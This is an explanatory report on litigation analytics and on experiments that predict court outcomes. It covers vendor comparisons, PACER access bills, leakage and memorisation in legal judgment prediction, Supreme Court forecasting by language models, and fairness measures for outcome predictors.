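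Some of the faults the researchers found look real. One question was how many summary-judgment rulings over five years had addressed whether an invention was the kind of thing that can be patented. Docket Navigator listed 156 rulings, 74 of them granting the motion. One search on Lex Machina returned 56 cases, and only two of the first five the researchers checked fitted the question. Lex Machina applied the date filter to the whole case rather than to the ruling, so a case open during the period could appear because of a decision made outside it. Docket Navigator tags individual documents, which suits questions about rulings better.

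Other results are weaker evidence about the products. Docket Navigator won a question about drug patents with 2,006 cases against 1,998, a gap of 0.4 percent, partly because it had a ready-made filter. Another question was how often the law firm Banner & Witcoff succeeded for patent owners when the patent office's appeal board decided whether to open a review of a patent. The researchers limited the Lex Machina search to proceedings that the board had opened, so all four results were openings, and Feit recorded a success rate of 100 percent. Docket Navigator showed six openings and four refusals, and Feit counted the six openings as successes. But a patent owner wants the board to refuse, so the firm's success rate on those figures was 40 percent, not 60.

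The comparison used Docket Navigator's answers as the standard. Feit reports several spot checks of Lex Machina's results but none of Docket Navigator's. LexisNexis declined an invitation to review the searches, citing company policy. Feit acknowledges that Docket Navigator wrote the questions and that four other researchers might have done better. The comparison is good evidence that experienced users could struggle to get certain patent statistics from Lex Machina. It can't establish which product was more accurate overall, because a competitor chose the questions and nobody independently checked Docket Navigator's answers.

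Neither comparison describes the products on sale now. LawNext's tables were current on 15 July 2019, when Lex Machina did not analyse the outcomes of appeals. By 2024 its antitrust report covered federal appellate courts, according to Lex Machina's *Press Releases*, and the company had extended its enhanced state coverage to 100 courts. Later comparisons have been descriptive. For example, Colorado Lawyer's *Litigation Analytics Using Westlaw, Lexis, and Bloomberg Law* (2023) discusses three publishers' tools. Nobody appears to have repeated the librarians' test and published the results. A repeat would be more useful now that vendors have added assistants, because a user who types a question into a chat box no longer chooses the order of the filters.

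### Vendors' replies

Vendors answer that people correct PACER's errors. The ABA Journal found that all of them used some human review, from random audits to Docket Navigator's legal editors, who enter the data by hand. Becker argues that software needs lawyers to spot anomalies. His example is the Eastern District of Louisiana, which had more than 7,500 insurance cases, the most of any district. All but about 1,100 arose from hurricanes, so the total could mislead a lawyer into thinking the district is a good place for insurance suits.

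*Litigation Analytics* (2019) describes a system that uses deep learning to extract each party's outcome from millions of federal dockets, because doing so by hand would be very labour-intensive. Docket Navigator's editors, by contrast, covered four areas of law. Docket Navigator and Lex Machina, which both stress human review, had the two highest counts for Irell & Manella. This fits Becker's argument, but both companies also began with patent cases, so better coverage of patents could explain the high counts equally well. Editors who correct misread rulings still can't make up for filings that their company never bought.

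Becker advises buyers to put difficult questions to several tools and compare the answers, as the librarians did. They asked vendors to publish the limits of their coverage and to show users how to build reliable searches. Better instructions would have helped with the Westlaw Edge filters, but an on-screen warning would help more when a product returns zero without explanation.

### Proposals to open the courts' records

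Alexander proposes making federal and state court records free and easy to obtain in bulk. Congress has considered this for the federal courts several times. The House of Representatives passed an Open Courts Act in December 2020, but it stalled in the Senate. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved another version a year later. Judge Roslynn Mauskopf warned the House committee that the bill would disrupt a "backbone system" of court funding (Law360's *Free PACER Searches May Require More Money For Judiciary*). Congress left the bill out of its spending package in December 2022, according to Justia.

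Senators John Kennedy and Ron Wyden introduced a new version of the Open Courts Act on 2 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. The *Open Courts Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require one system for the federal courts, with search, bulk downloads and an interface for other software to retrieve records. Fix the Court (2026), a group that campaigns for more open courts, says the bill would end the PACER paywall. The courts would have five years to build the system, or six if they certified that they needed the extra time. Until then, anyone who incurred $25,000 or more in fees in a quarter, or used bulk access, would pay extra. Analytics companies could therefore face higher costs for several years before the records became free.

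The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Arizona (2026) announced that PACER fees will rise from 10 to 12 cents a page for five years, starting on 1 January 2027, to help pay for a replacement system. Fees will be waived for users who run up $40 or less in a quarter, up from $30. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts also plans a better search tool covering dockets and documents across the federal judiciary. The higher waiver limit and better search will help someone looking up one case more than a researcher who needs every ruling by a judge.

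Free bulk data would let outsiders build a complete answer key and publish each product's errors without requiring vendors to reveal their methods. Budget would also no longer be a reason for gaps in coverage. But the bill would not open state court records or confidential settlements, and its section on data standards doesn't mention the single nature-of-suit code.

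## Experiments on predicting court decisions before they are made

A test of an outcome predictor can be unfair even with complete court records. In most published experiments, researchers gave the software text that judges wrote after deciding the case, so the resulting accuracies are weak evidence of how well it would predict the outcome of a pending case.

In a well-known 2016 study, Nikolaos Aletras and three co-authors reported that their software could tell, with an average accuracy of 79 percent, whether the European Court of Human Rights had found that a state violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Pasquale and Cashwell (2018) explain in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism* that the software took the 2,000 most frequent sequences of one to four words in the judgments and grouped those that appeared in similar contexts into topics. A support vector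 machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups, then learned which words and topics went with a violation. The researchers had discarded cases at random until violations made up half of the total, so guessing would have scored 50 percent.

Pasquale and Cashwell object that none of this was prediction. The facts came from the "Circumstances" section of the judgment, which the court writes itself and releases with its decision. They compare the exercise to "predicting" whether a judge had cereal for breakfast from a report on what was on the plate. A judge who writes up the facts knows the result, and has reason to stress the facts that support it and pass over those that don't. This is leakage, which means that the test data contain information that would not be available when making a real prediction. Aletras suggested to the media that such software could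 pick out the applications most likely to involve violations, but at that stage the court has not yet written a Circumstances section.

Aletras and his co-authors conceded that the section is not always neutral, but argued that the court has limited powers to find facts and that the parties seldom dispute the facts as it states them. They assumed the text was similar enough to the applications and briefs to stand in for them. Pasquale and Cashwell saw little reason to accept this. They also point out that the sample included only judgments in English, which are about a third of the total, and only those on three articles of the Convention. All the cases had passed the court's admissibility checks, which most applications fail. Even without the leakage, a person deciding whether to apply would therefore learn little about her chances from the 79 percent accuracy figure.

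### The survey of 171 papers

Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, collected 171 English-language papers, published between 2014 and August 2023, that claimed to predict court decisions. They used each paper's description of its data to check how many relied on input that had existed before the judgment.

Of the 171 papers, 78 dealt with Chinese courts and at least 27 with the European Court of Human Rights. Only 12 of the 171, or 7 percent, used data suited to prediction, and seven of those used text. Another three might have qualified, but their data were private. Reported accuracies reached 99 percent for French courts and 98 percent for the European court, but the 12 suitable papers, which covered nine courts, reported accuracies between 56 and 79 percent.

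Medvedeva and McBride trace part of the confusion to the word "prediction". In machine learning it can mean assigning a label to any item the model has not seen, including a case decided years ago, while lawyers take it to refer to the future. They also explain why the facts in a judgment are a poor substitute for what a lawyer knows beforehand. The two sides give conflicting accounts, witnesses say something different at the hearing, and a trial court has to decide whom to believe. By the time the facts appear in a judgment, the court has settled some of the questions that made the case uncertain.

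The survey cites a 2021 study by Medvedeva and four colleagues that directly tested the assumption Aletras and his co-authors made. For some applications, the European court publishes a summary of the facts while the case is still pending. The study compared models that used these summaries with models that used the facts in final judgments. The best model had an F1 score of 0.92 on final judgments and 0.64 on the earlier summaries.

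Leakage may not explain the whole gap. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) note in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* that documents from before a decision may also lack information that later mattered to the court. Either way, 0.64 is the relevant figure for a lawyer with a pending case, because she doesn't have that information yet.

### What happens when researchers remove the giveaways

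Watson and colleagues tried to measure and remove leakage inside judgments. They used 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which decides disputes between workers and employers. The models received a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, which a language model had extracted from the judgment under instructions to leave out the result. Annotators still found hints of the outcome in 26 percent of the test claims.

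The best model reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for wins, losses and other outcomes) of 0.62. Law PhD students specialising in employment law, who read the same text, scored about 0.51. Watson and colleagues then used a language model to pick out 200 three-word phrases that seemed to reveal the outcome, such as "claimant failed to". A model given only those phrases scored 0.56. But when the researchers deleted the phrases and retrained the original model, its score fell only from 0.623 to 0.616. They conclude that published judgments remain usable if researchers audit them for leaks of the outcome.

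This is encouraging, but the list of phrases was rough. A law professor who checked a sample of 30 phrases agreed with the language model's classification only 53 percent of the time. One phrase listed as giving away the outcome, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the ordinary name for a claim over unpaid wages, which the worker knows from the start. Some of the 0.56 therefore reflects legitimate information. Deleting phrases also leaves the judge's selection of facts in place. To find out how much that selection matters, researchers would need the forms that workers and employers file at the outset, which they can rarely get.

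### Complaints, briefs and lower-court rulings

US courts release more of these early documents. *ClassActionPrediction* (Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues, 2022) used about 10,800 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from class actions filed between 2012 and 2022. In a class action, one person sues on behalf of many. Its models were right 63 percent of the time when given the plaintiff's facts and allegations, and up to 67 percent when given the allegations alone. Always predicting that the plaintiff would lose would have been right 51 percent of the time.

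Legal experts who read 200 of the complaints were right 53 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for a model. With 200 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the experts runs from about 46 to 60 percent, so they may have done no better than a coin toss. The experts were final-year law students and employees of Darrow, the company behind the study, and litigators who knew the courts might have done better.

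Semo and colleagues counted every settlement as a win for the plaintiff, and settlements made up 49 percent of the cases. Another 42 percent were unopposed dismissals, which counted as losses. Judges had granted a motion to dismiss in only 7 percent. The models therefore learned mainly to distinguish settlements from unopposed dismissals. A litigation funder might pay for that, but it has little to do with how a judge will rule. Stoškus (2026) points out in *Predicting Patent Litigation Outcomes Using Large Language Model-Based Data Extraction* that a case can be recorded as "dismissed" after a private settlement, so even this distinction is unclear.

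The other text experiments in Medvedeva and McBride's survey also had modest results:

- Tippett and colleagues used legal briefs and scored 0.48 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.
- Two studies used lower-court decisions to predict the rulings of higher courts. One reported an F1 score of 57 percent and the other a Matthews coefficient of 0.37.
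- For pending cases at the European court, one study reached 75 percent accuracy. A later one with a smaller dataset got 65 to 68 percent, depending on the year it tested.

McConnell and colleagues (2021) also worked from complaints. Medvedeva and McBride's survey gives their accuracy as 61 percent, but that figure should count as provisional. Medvedeva's later slides, *Legal technologies and their (potential) impact on legal practice* (2024), list no 61 percent among the scores of suitable studies, while 67 percent appears more than once. The survey also gives no baseline for this study or for the 75 percent at the European court, so both figures are hard to interpret. The Matthews coefficients are easier to interpret because guessing always scores about zero.

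None of the text-based experiments came near the 85 percent accuracy that Pre/Dicta advertises for motions to dismiss. This is a reason to ask for the company's test data, but it doesn't refute the figure, because the experiments covered different courts and questions.

### Forecasting the US Supreme Court

The most direct contests between software and people have involved predicting US Supreme Court decisions. Epstein (2004), in *Forecasting Supreme Court Decisions*, introduces a contest from the 2002–03 term, when two political scientists and two legal academics set out to forecast every argued case. The political scientists built a statistical model, and the legal academics asked experts for their predictions. According to Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, the model got 75 percent of the cases right. Individual experts averaged 59 percent, or 66 percent when the researchers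 pooled their votes on each case.

Forecasts of this court have to beat a high baseline. The justices choose their cases and tend to take those in which they suspect the lower court was wrong. Petitioners, the parties who ask for review, have historically won 66 percent of the time or more, according to Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*

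Stiglitz, a Cornell law professor, took an open language model, Llama 3.1, and trained it further on cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms. He kept the whole 2024 term for testing. The model used the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument, but had no access to commentary. It estimated how likely each justice was to vote for reversal, and he used simulations to turn those estimates into a forecast for the case.

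Stiglitz also ran two older approaches on the same term: the model from the 2002 contest and the one Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman described in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016). The human forecasts came from FantasySCOTUS, a website where people compete to predict the court's votes.

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes correct | Cases correct |
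|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | about 80% | 76% |
| Katz model | 68% | 75% |
| Katz model, using only what was known at oral argument | 68% | 73% |
| 2002 contest model, adapted | 68% | 72% |
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |

The two rows for the Katz model show a subtle form of leakage. Its original features included the date of the court's decision, which nobody knows at oral argument. A divided court may take longer to decide, so the date carries information about the result. Without such features, the model was no more accurate than always predicting reversal.

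Stiglitz's model predicted 46 of 56 cases correctly (82 percent), five more than the rule of always predicting reversal. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 70 to 90 percent, so one term isn't enough to show that the model is better than the rule or the crowd. The model also identified only seven of the 15 cases in which the court upheld the lower court. Its probabilities for individual votes were fairly well calibrated, with an average error of about six percentage points. The crowd had some advantages, since people could read the news and change their forecasts until shortly before the ruling.

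Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, before the term began, so its training data could not have included the rulings. However, Stiglitz used other language models to extract features from the filings. If any of those models had been trained on the rulings, the features could have contained hints of the results.

### Why accuracy falls over time

Predictions rely on courts continuing to treat similar cases as they did before. Stiglitz notes that this assumption can fail at the Supreme Court when a new justice arrives, the mix of cases changes, or a technical area of law becomes a partisan issue. The model from the 2002 contest had an extreme version of this problem. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* criticises it for fitting only the nine justices who sat together from 1994 to 2005, which made it impossible to evaluate on any other period.

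Trial courts also change over time. Stoškus, in a master's thesis at Vilnius University, built models from 29,084 US patent suits filed between 2003 and 2020. When he split the data at 2016 and used the earlier cases to predict the later ones, the models became worse at predicting which suits would settle. He attributes this to shifts in patent litigation over the period. A single ruling can cause such a shift. In 2017, the Supreme Court restricted where patent owners can sue, which moved many suits to other courts. A model trained on earlier suits would have been out of date within months.

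Standard cross-validation, a common way of testing, hides this decline. Researchers shuffle their cases and repeatedly hold some back for testing, so a model can learn from some 2019 cases before it "predicts" others. Stiglitz warns that this inflates accuracy, because cases from the same term share influences such as the public mood and relations among the justices. One Supreme Court study that reported 74 percent accuracy used this method. A vendor can avoid the problem by testing only on cases later than any in the training data, and should repeat the test every year.

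### Language models that have already read the judgment

A language model's training text may include the judgment in a case, news reports about it and later cases that cite it. If a researcher gives the model only the complaint from a 2022 lawsuit and asks who will win, the model may reproduce the result from its training text, even though the complaint contains no trace of it. The methods that Watson and colleagues used to clean their text can't prevent this, because the information is in the model's weights.

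Current models have memorised a great deal of case law. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested whether models could pick, from five options, the legal holding for which a court cited an earlier case. Given only the citation, the strongest models were right more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The models did not depend on this memory when they had the full passage, since replacing real case names with invented ones lowered the accuracy of the specialised decision models by at most 2.2 percentage points.

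Memory can matter more in forecasts of world events. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions resolved before their training data ended than on later ones. By contrast, *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) found no sign that models did better on court registry decisions they could have seen in training than on others, though this does not rule out memorisation.

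In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) asked a model to forecast 100 recent Supreme Court cases as if the rulings had not yet come out. They split its reasoning into separate claims, checked when each became public, and estimated how much each one affected the forecast. Claims that became public after the forecast date carried about 12 percent of the weight. Their full method for removing such claims cut that share to 6 percent and left the score almost unchanged, moving it from 0.815 to 0.818.

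Each score is 1 minus the squared error of the predicted probability, not an accuracy, so a forecaster who always said 50 percent would get 0.75. The method examines only the model's written reasons, so it can miss a model that has memorized the result but cites only facts from before the ruling.

The surest test is to record forecasts before the court rules, as Medvedeva and McBride recommended in 2023. *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (National Law Review, 2026) reports such a test for *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police use of phone location records. Three commercial products, CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé, received the same filings. All three forecast a reversal in favour of Chatrie, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2, with the majority objecting to the search. Feldman reports that the court later held 6–3 that obtaining the records was a search, although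 press coverage of the argument had suggested the opposite. The products did well on the direction of the ruling, but always predicting a win for the petitioner would also have favoured Chatrie. The article acknowledges that one case can't establish reliability.

*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the term that began in October 2025. All four models were released before the term opened. They predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual measures overstated their ability. Much of their accuracy on individual justices came from the justices' usual ideological divisions. The models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the court resolved on narrow technical grounds.

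Earlier language models were much weaker, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 agreed with the court in 46 to 54 percent of test runs on cases that had divided the judges. By contrast, Stiglitz cites a 2026 paper by Amit Haim and colleagues in which general-purpose models got 76 to 82 percent of the Supreme Court's 2023-term cases right, slightly below the human crowd. Those rulings had been public since mid-2024, so whether these were forecasts depends on when each model's training data ended.

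The best software tested predicts Supreme Court decisions about as well as a good human crowd and somewhat better than the simplest rule. Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the best accuracy may now be higher. For trial courts, which handle most of the disputes that clients ask about, the best evidence on predictions from early documents still comes from studies before 2024, which found accuracy of 60 to 70 percent. There is also less data to learn from in those courts, because few trial judges have left as full a public record as a Supreme Court justice.

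### The case for sorting decided cases

Software that can't forecast may still be useful for studying courts. In 2023, Medvedeva and two colleagues proposed that researchers distinguish three tasks: identifying the outcome stated in a judgment, categorising judgments by outcome, and forecasting. Identifying outcomes is useful on its own because court records often omit who won. Stoškus needed to do this to build his dataset, and his language model's labels matched hand-coded ones in 81 percent of a sample of 300 cases. Litigation analytics also depends on it. Categorising judgments can show which kinds of facts tend to accompany which results and help scholars find rulings that don't fit the pattern.

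Aletras and his co-authors had the more ambitious aim of helping to settle whether facts or law matter more to judges. Pasquale and Cashwell reply that the study was set up in a way that favoured the answer it reached, partly because the admissibility stage had already removed many cases that depended on legal rules. The judge's account of the facts is also part of the justification for the ruling, so a close match between the account and the ruling may reflect how judges write more than how they decide.

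Forecasts made from earlier documents avoid that second problem, and Stiglitz uses his to study the court. His model was more accurate with the transcripts of oral argument than without them, which suggests that the justices' questions reveal how they will vote. It was right in 90 percent of the cases decided in June, when the court issues its most contested rulings, but was less accurate in criminal procedure cases. Stiglitz interprets the lower accuracy as a sign that discretion plays a larger part in those cases. However, the term had 56 cases, so each area of law contributes only a handful.

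## Experiments that measure bias in outcome predictions

An outcome predictor that reproduced every past ruling would reproduce the unfair ones too. Accuracy tests can't detect this unfairness, because they count the court's decision as the right answer. Researchers have looked for bias by comparing a model's results for different groups of people, and by using models to compare judges. They have found large gaps between groups and between judges, but have found it much harder to show which gaps are unfair.

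### How bias gets into the data

Bias enters a model most directly through the labels. If judges have rejected women's claims more often than equally strong claims by men, those rejections enter the training data as correct answers. The model then learns that features typical of women's claims predict a loss.

Many people are missing from records of court rulings. Alexander cites a 2017 study by the largest US funder of civil legal aid, in which 71 percent of low-income households had needed help with a civil legal problem in the past year. They got inadequate help or none for 86 percent of those problems. If a tenant moves out because she can't find a lawyer, no court rules on her case, so a model can't learn how tenants like her would do with proper help.

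Settlements can bias predictions even for people who do get help. Suppose two groups each have 50 strong claims, which win 80 percent of the time in court, and 50 weak ones, which win 20 percent of the time. The first group takes all 100 claims to court and wins half. The second group has less money, so it settles 40 of its strong claims early and wins 18 of the remaining 60, or 30 percent. A model trained on these court outcomes will rate the second group's chances as worse, even though both groups had equally strong claims, unless its data include the strength of each claim.

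Experiments on bias can also miss unpublished decisions. In *When Fairness Isn't Statistical*, Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025) studied 59,112 Canadian refugee decisions from 1996 to 2022, but had no access to those withheld from the public for privacy reasons. About 92 percent of the decisions they studied came from the appeal division, and the researchers warn that the sample may contain too many or too few cases from some judges, regions or groups of claimants.

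Deleting gender or ethnicity from the data doesn't solve the problem, because other features can act as proxies. Alexander's example of the lawyer's name, which may predict a win because good lawyers choose strong cases, also raises a question of fairness. If two workers have equally strong claims, but one has a selective lawyer and the other has a legal-aid lawyer who accepts nearly everyone, a model that uses the lawyer's name will give the first worker better odds. If firms then use the model to decide which clients to accept, the second worker will find it harder to hire a better-known lawyer. Alexander suggests that better data on the merits of cases would help developers avoid this problem.

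### Three measures of fairness between groups

El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, use three common measures. For a model that predicts whether claimants will win, they work as follows:

- The demographic parity difference is the gap between the shares of each group that the model predicts will win. Zero means equal shares.
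- Disparate impact is the lower of those shares divided by the higher. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.
- The equalized odds difference takes the actual results into account. It compares the groups' true-positive rates (the share of actual winners whom the model predicted to win) and their false-positive rates (the share of actual losers whom it predicted to win), and reports the larger gap.

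Suppose a court hears 100 claimants from each of two groups, and 60 win in the first group and 40 in the second. One model predicts every result correctly. Another predicts exactly 50 wins in each group and makes as few mistakes as that allows.

| Measure | Model that copies every ruling | Model that predicts 50 wins per group |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | 0.20 | 0 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.67 | 1.00 |
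| Equalized odds difference | 0 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 90% |

The copying model fails the four-fifths rule but has a perfect equalized odds score, because it predicts every ruling correctly. If 20 of the second group's losing claimants should have won, then measured against what a fair court would have decided, the model predicts wins for all 60 deserving claimants in the first group but only 40 of 60 in the second, and the equalized odds difference is 0.33. Calculating that figure requires knowing which 20 rulings were wrong, so the equalized odds difference can't reveal bias in the labels.

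In the example, the two groups actually won 60 and 40 cases, so any model that predicts the same number of wins for both must get at least 20 of the 200 cases wrong. Those are real errors if the court's rulings were fair, but if 20 of the rulings were unfair, some of the model's "errors" may be corrections, and its lower accuracy is no reason to reject it.

None of these measures is a legal test of discrimination. Xiang (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, warns that machine-learning researchers often borrow legal terms without understanding them deeply. Disparate impact is an example. US agencies adopted the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for hiring tests, and an employer whose ratio falls below 0.8 can still try to justify the test. A ratio calculated from a model's output doesn't include this justification step.

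### FairLex and its four sets of cases

*FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) was the first broad attempt to compare such gaps across legal systems. This benchmark, a shared set of test data, contains cases in five languages, along with characteristics of the parties, courts or disputes.

| Cases | What the model predicts | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights, 11,000 | Articles of the Convention violated | Defendant state, applicant's age and gender |
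| US Supreme Court, 9,262 | Subject of the dispute | Type of respondent, liberal or conservative result |
| Swiss Federal Supreme Court, 85,000 | Approval or dismissal | Language, region, area of law |
| Chinese criminal cases, about 100,000 | Length of sentence, in six bands | Defendant's gender, region |

Chalkidis and colleagues call a model fair if it performs about equally well for every group. They found clear performance gaps in many of their comparisons, such as between cases against central and eastern European states and cases against other states, and between Swiss civil and criminal cases.

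Such a gap matters to a lawyer because a forecast that is reliable for one client may be much less reliable for another. But the definition, like equalized odds, doesn't detect bias in the rulings themselves, since a model that copied every biased ruling would perform equally well for everyone. The US task sorts finished opinions by subject rather than predicting outcomes. For the European court, the models read facts taken from the judgments themselves, so leakage may affect the scores. FairLex dates from 2022 and tested models far weaker than today's, so the size of the gaps it found is weak evidence about current systems.

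Chalkidis and colleagues cite two older findings that point to larger differences. In 2016, Julia Angwin and her co-authors reported that Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to be wrongly labeled high-risk by COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool. This is a gap in false-positive rates, one of the two rates that equalized odds compares. In 2021, Yuzhong Wang and colleagues found severe gaps between men and women in models trained on Chinese criminal cases, with the worst gaps for more serious crimes.

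### Attempts to reduce the gaps

Most of the methods tested in FairLex change how training uses a model's errors. Ordinary training adjusts the model to reduce its average error over all cases, so the model can do well overall while doing badly on a small group. The alternatives draw an equal number of cases from each group. One then gives more weight to groups on which the model does badly, and another adds a penalty when errors differ between groups. A third, adversarial removal, trains a second classifier to predict the protected characteristic, such as gender, from the main model's internal representation of a case, and trains the main model to make that prediction harder.

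None of these methods guaranteed fairness or consistently narrowed the gaps. El Kacemi and colleagues report that Brandl and co-authors reached a similar result when they tested five methods on cases from the European court, comparing eastern European states with the rest.

El Kacemi and colleagues also tested their own method. The "SCM" in their title stands for "stereotype content model", a theory from psychology, not "structural causal model". According to this theory, people judge social groups mainly by warmth (how well-meaning they seem) and competence. Language models learn these associations from text, so they may treat groups differently even when a document doesn't name the group.

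The researchers used 11,000 judgments of the European court and LegalBERT, a small language model trained on legal text. During training they added a penalty that pushed apart the model's representations of 38 pairs of opposite words related to warmth and competence. They trained the model five times with the penalty and five times without it, because results vary with the random starting point. They decided in advance to count only a fall of at least 0.05 in the parity difference as meaningful.

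| Average of five runs | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Parity difference, gender | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| Parity difference, ethnicity | 0.119 | 0.117 |
| Equalized odds difference, gender | 0.216 | 0.193 |
| Equalized odds difference, ethnicity | 0.185 | 0.203 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.670 | 0.656 |

The penalty did not make the predictions fairer by any consistent measure. It also had little or no effect on accuracy, since the drop in macro-F1 was about as large as the normal variation between runs. The score rose in one of the five runs, so a team that trained the model only once might have reported an improvement.

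The penalty did make the model's explanations less faithful. When the researchers kept only the 5 percent of words that an explanation method ranked as most important, the prediction moved by 0.128 without the penalty and 0.170 with it. Pairing the same words at random produced the same pattern, so warmth and competence did not cause it. A developer who changes a model to reduce bias should therefore retest both its fairness and its explanations.

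The way the study formed its groups weakens its findings on bias. The researchers had no record of each applicant's gender or ethnicity, so they searched the judgments for keywords. Of the 1,000 test documents, 931 contained a gender keyword, so the gender figures compare those documents with the 69 that didn't, rather than women with men. The ethnicity keywords included "refugee" and "asylum-seeker". Refugees and asylum-seekers bring different legal complaints from, say, a company in a tax dispute, so some of the 0.119 difference probably comes from the type of case.

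It is also unclear how far the task counts as predicting outcomes. El Kacemi and colleagues describe the labels as alleged violations, but 914 of the 9,000 training cases have no label, which suggests that the labels record violations the court found. Either way, the facts come from judgments, so the task tests how well models classify cases that have already been decided.

### Changing the claimant and keeping the case

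A more direct test keeps the facts of a case the same and changes only the person. The standard behind it is usually called *counterfactual fairness*. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) defines this as whether a person's result would stay the same if he or she had belonged to a different group. The test suits language models well because a researcher can give a model a claim for unfair dismissal, change the worker's name and pronouns, and compare the two forecasts. FairLex and the study by El Kacemi and colleagues instead compared different cases, so differences in the facts could explain some of the gaps.

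A test that changes a person's attributes and compares the forecasts needs many cases and repeated runs, since a language model may answer the same question differently each time. The researcher also has to choose attributes that shouldn't matter legally. Changing a refugee's nationality, for example, changes the danger she would face at home, so a good model would take it into account. Even if the forecasts stay the same, the model may still use proxies that the researcher didn't change, such as occupation.

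*Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* uses outcome prediction to study how much judges' decisions vary, rather than to look for bias in a model. Wang and colleagues had done something similar for Chinese provinces. According to *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025), they trained a separate "virtual judge" on each province's criminal cases, gave all of these models the same cases and measured how far the predicted sentences differed. They first checked the method on artificial data in which they had raised or lowered the sentences by known amounts. On the real cases, they found significant differences between regions.

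### Does it help to know the judge?

Zambrano applied the same approach to individual French judges. The data were 18,937 appeal court rulings, from 10,306 cases, on where a child should live after the parents separate. French law gives judges a lot of freedom in these disputes, so personal differences should be easier to find than in most areas. France restricts the profiling of judges, so Zambrano replaced their names with invented ones.

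A language model, Llama 3.3, extracted the facts of each case, such as what each parent had asked for, whether there was a history of abuse and how close the parents lived to each other. Zambrano then trained 13 "specialist" models, each on the rulings of a single judge who had decided more than 300 cases, and a "generalist" model on 11,975 rulings by all the other judges. The models predicted whether the child would live with the mother (67 percent of rulings), with the father (22 percent) or with both (about 10 percent).

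Zambrano repeated the comparison with three standard algorithms. With random forest, which combines many decision trees, the specialist scored higher than the generalist on the judge's own cases for all 13 judges, by an average of about five points of macro-F1 on a scale of 100. With each of the other two algorithms, the specialist scored higher for nine of the 13 judges. This is weak evidence, because specialists would score higher for at least nine of 13 judges about 13 percent of the time by chance alone.

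The study's main comparison, an F1 score of 92.85 for the best specialist and 82.63 for the generalist, exaggerates the difference. The two scores come from different algorithms and different test cases, and the specialist's test set had only 63 rulings. When Zambrano ran the same algorithm again with a different balance of training cases, the generalist scored 88.59 on that judge's rulings and the specialist scored 86.54. Scores from such small tests are also noisy. For example, a model trained on the rulings of a judge in Besançon, in eastern France, scored 92 on the rulings of a judge on the island of Réunion, while the model trained on the Réunion judge's own rulings scored only 85.

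Some of the specialists' advantage may come from siblings being split between the training and test data. Each child counts as a separate ruling, and Zambrano held back 20 percent of each judge's rulings for testing, apparently without keeping siblings together. Since siblings often go to the same parent, a specialist could have learned from one child's result and used it to predict the other's. The generalist was not trained on that judge's cases, so it could not benefit in this way. Zambrano could settle this by repeating the test with whole families held back.

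A judge's model may also reflect local conditions. Caen and Lyon each had two judges who sat only there, which allows a rough check. With random forest, each judge's model beat the model for the other judge at the same court, by two to ten points. This supports Zambrano's view that the judge matters as well as the court, but the problem with siblings affects these comparisons too.

In 2020, Medvedeva and two colleagues predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights using only the judges' surnames. They were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But a surname can indicate the country involved, because the judge elected for the defendant state normally sits on the case, and some countries lose more often than others, whoever hears the case. The accuracy could therefore reflect differences between countries, although Zambrano takes it as striking evidence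 that the judge influences the outcome.

### Why a gap doesn't prove unfairness

Barale and colleagues question whether any of these methods can be used to determine if a legal decision was fair. They applied three methods to their set of Canadian refugee decisions, 27 percent of which granted protection.

The study first compared grant rates, which ranged from 0 to 100 percent between judges and from 2.5 percent in 2000 to 40.1 percent in 2012. Women succeeded in 20 percent of cases, minors in 16.4 percent and LGBTQIA+ claimants in 12.2 percent, compared with an average of 26.3 percent. The rate for women was less than four-fifths of the average.

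The second method converted each decision's text into numbers and grouped decisions with similar language. It produced two clusters, with grant rates of 7.2 and 40.6 percent. The clusters did not differ significantly by the claimant's gender, the year or the city, although the first method had found gaps by all three. The clusters are hard to interpret because the text includes the judge's reasons and the result.

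For the third method, the researchers trained models to predict the outcome. A random forest correctly identified 86.1 percent of the successful men and 80.8 percent of the successful women. A neural network that read the full text identified 97.8 percent of the successful men and 99.8 percent of the successful women. Whether an auditor concluded that prediction worked better for men or for women would therefore depend on the model they used.

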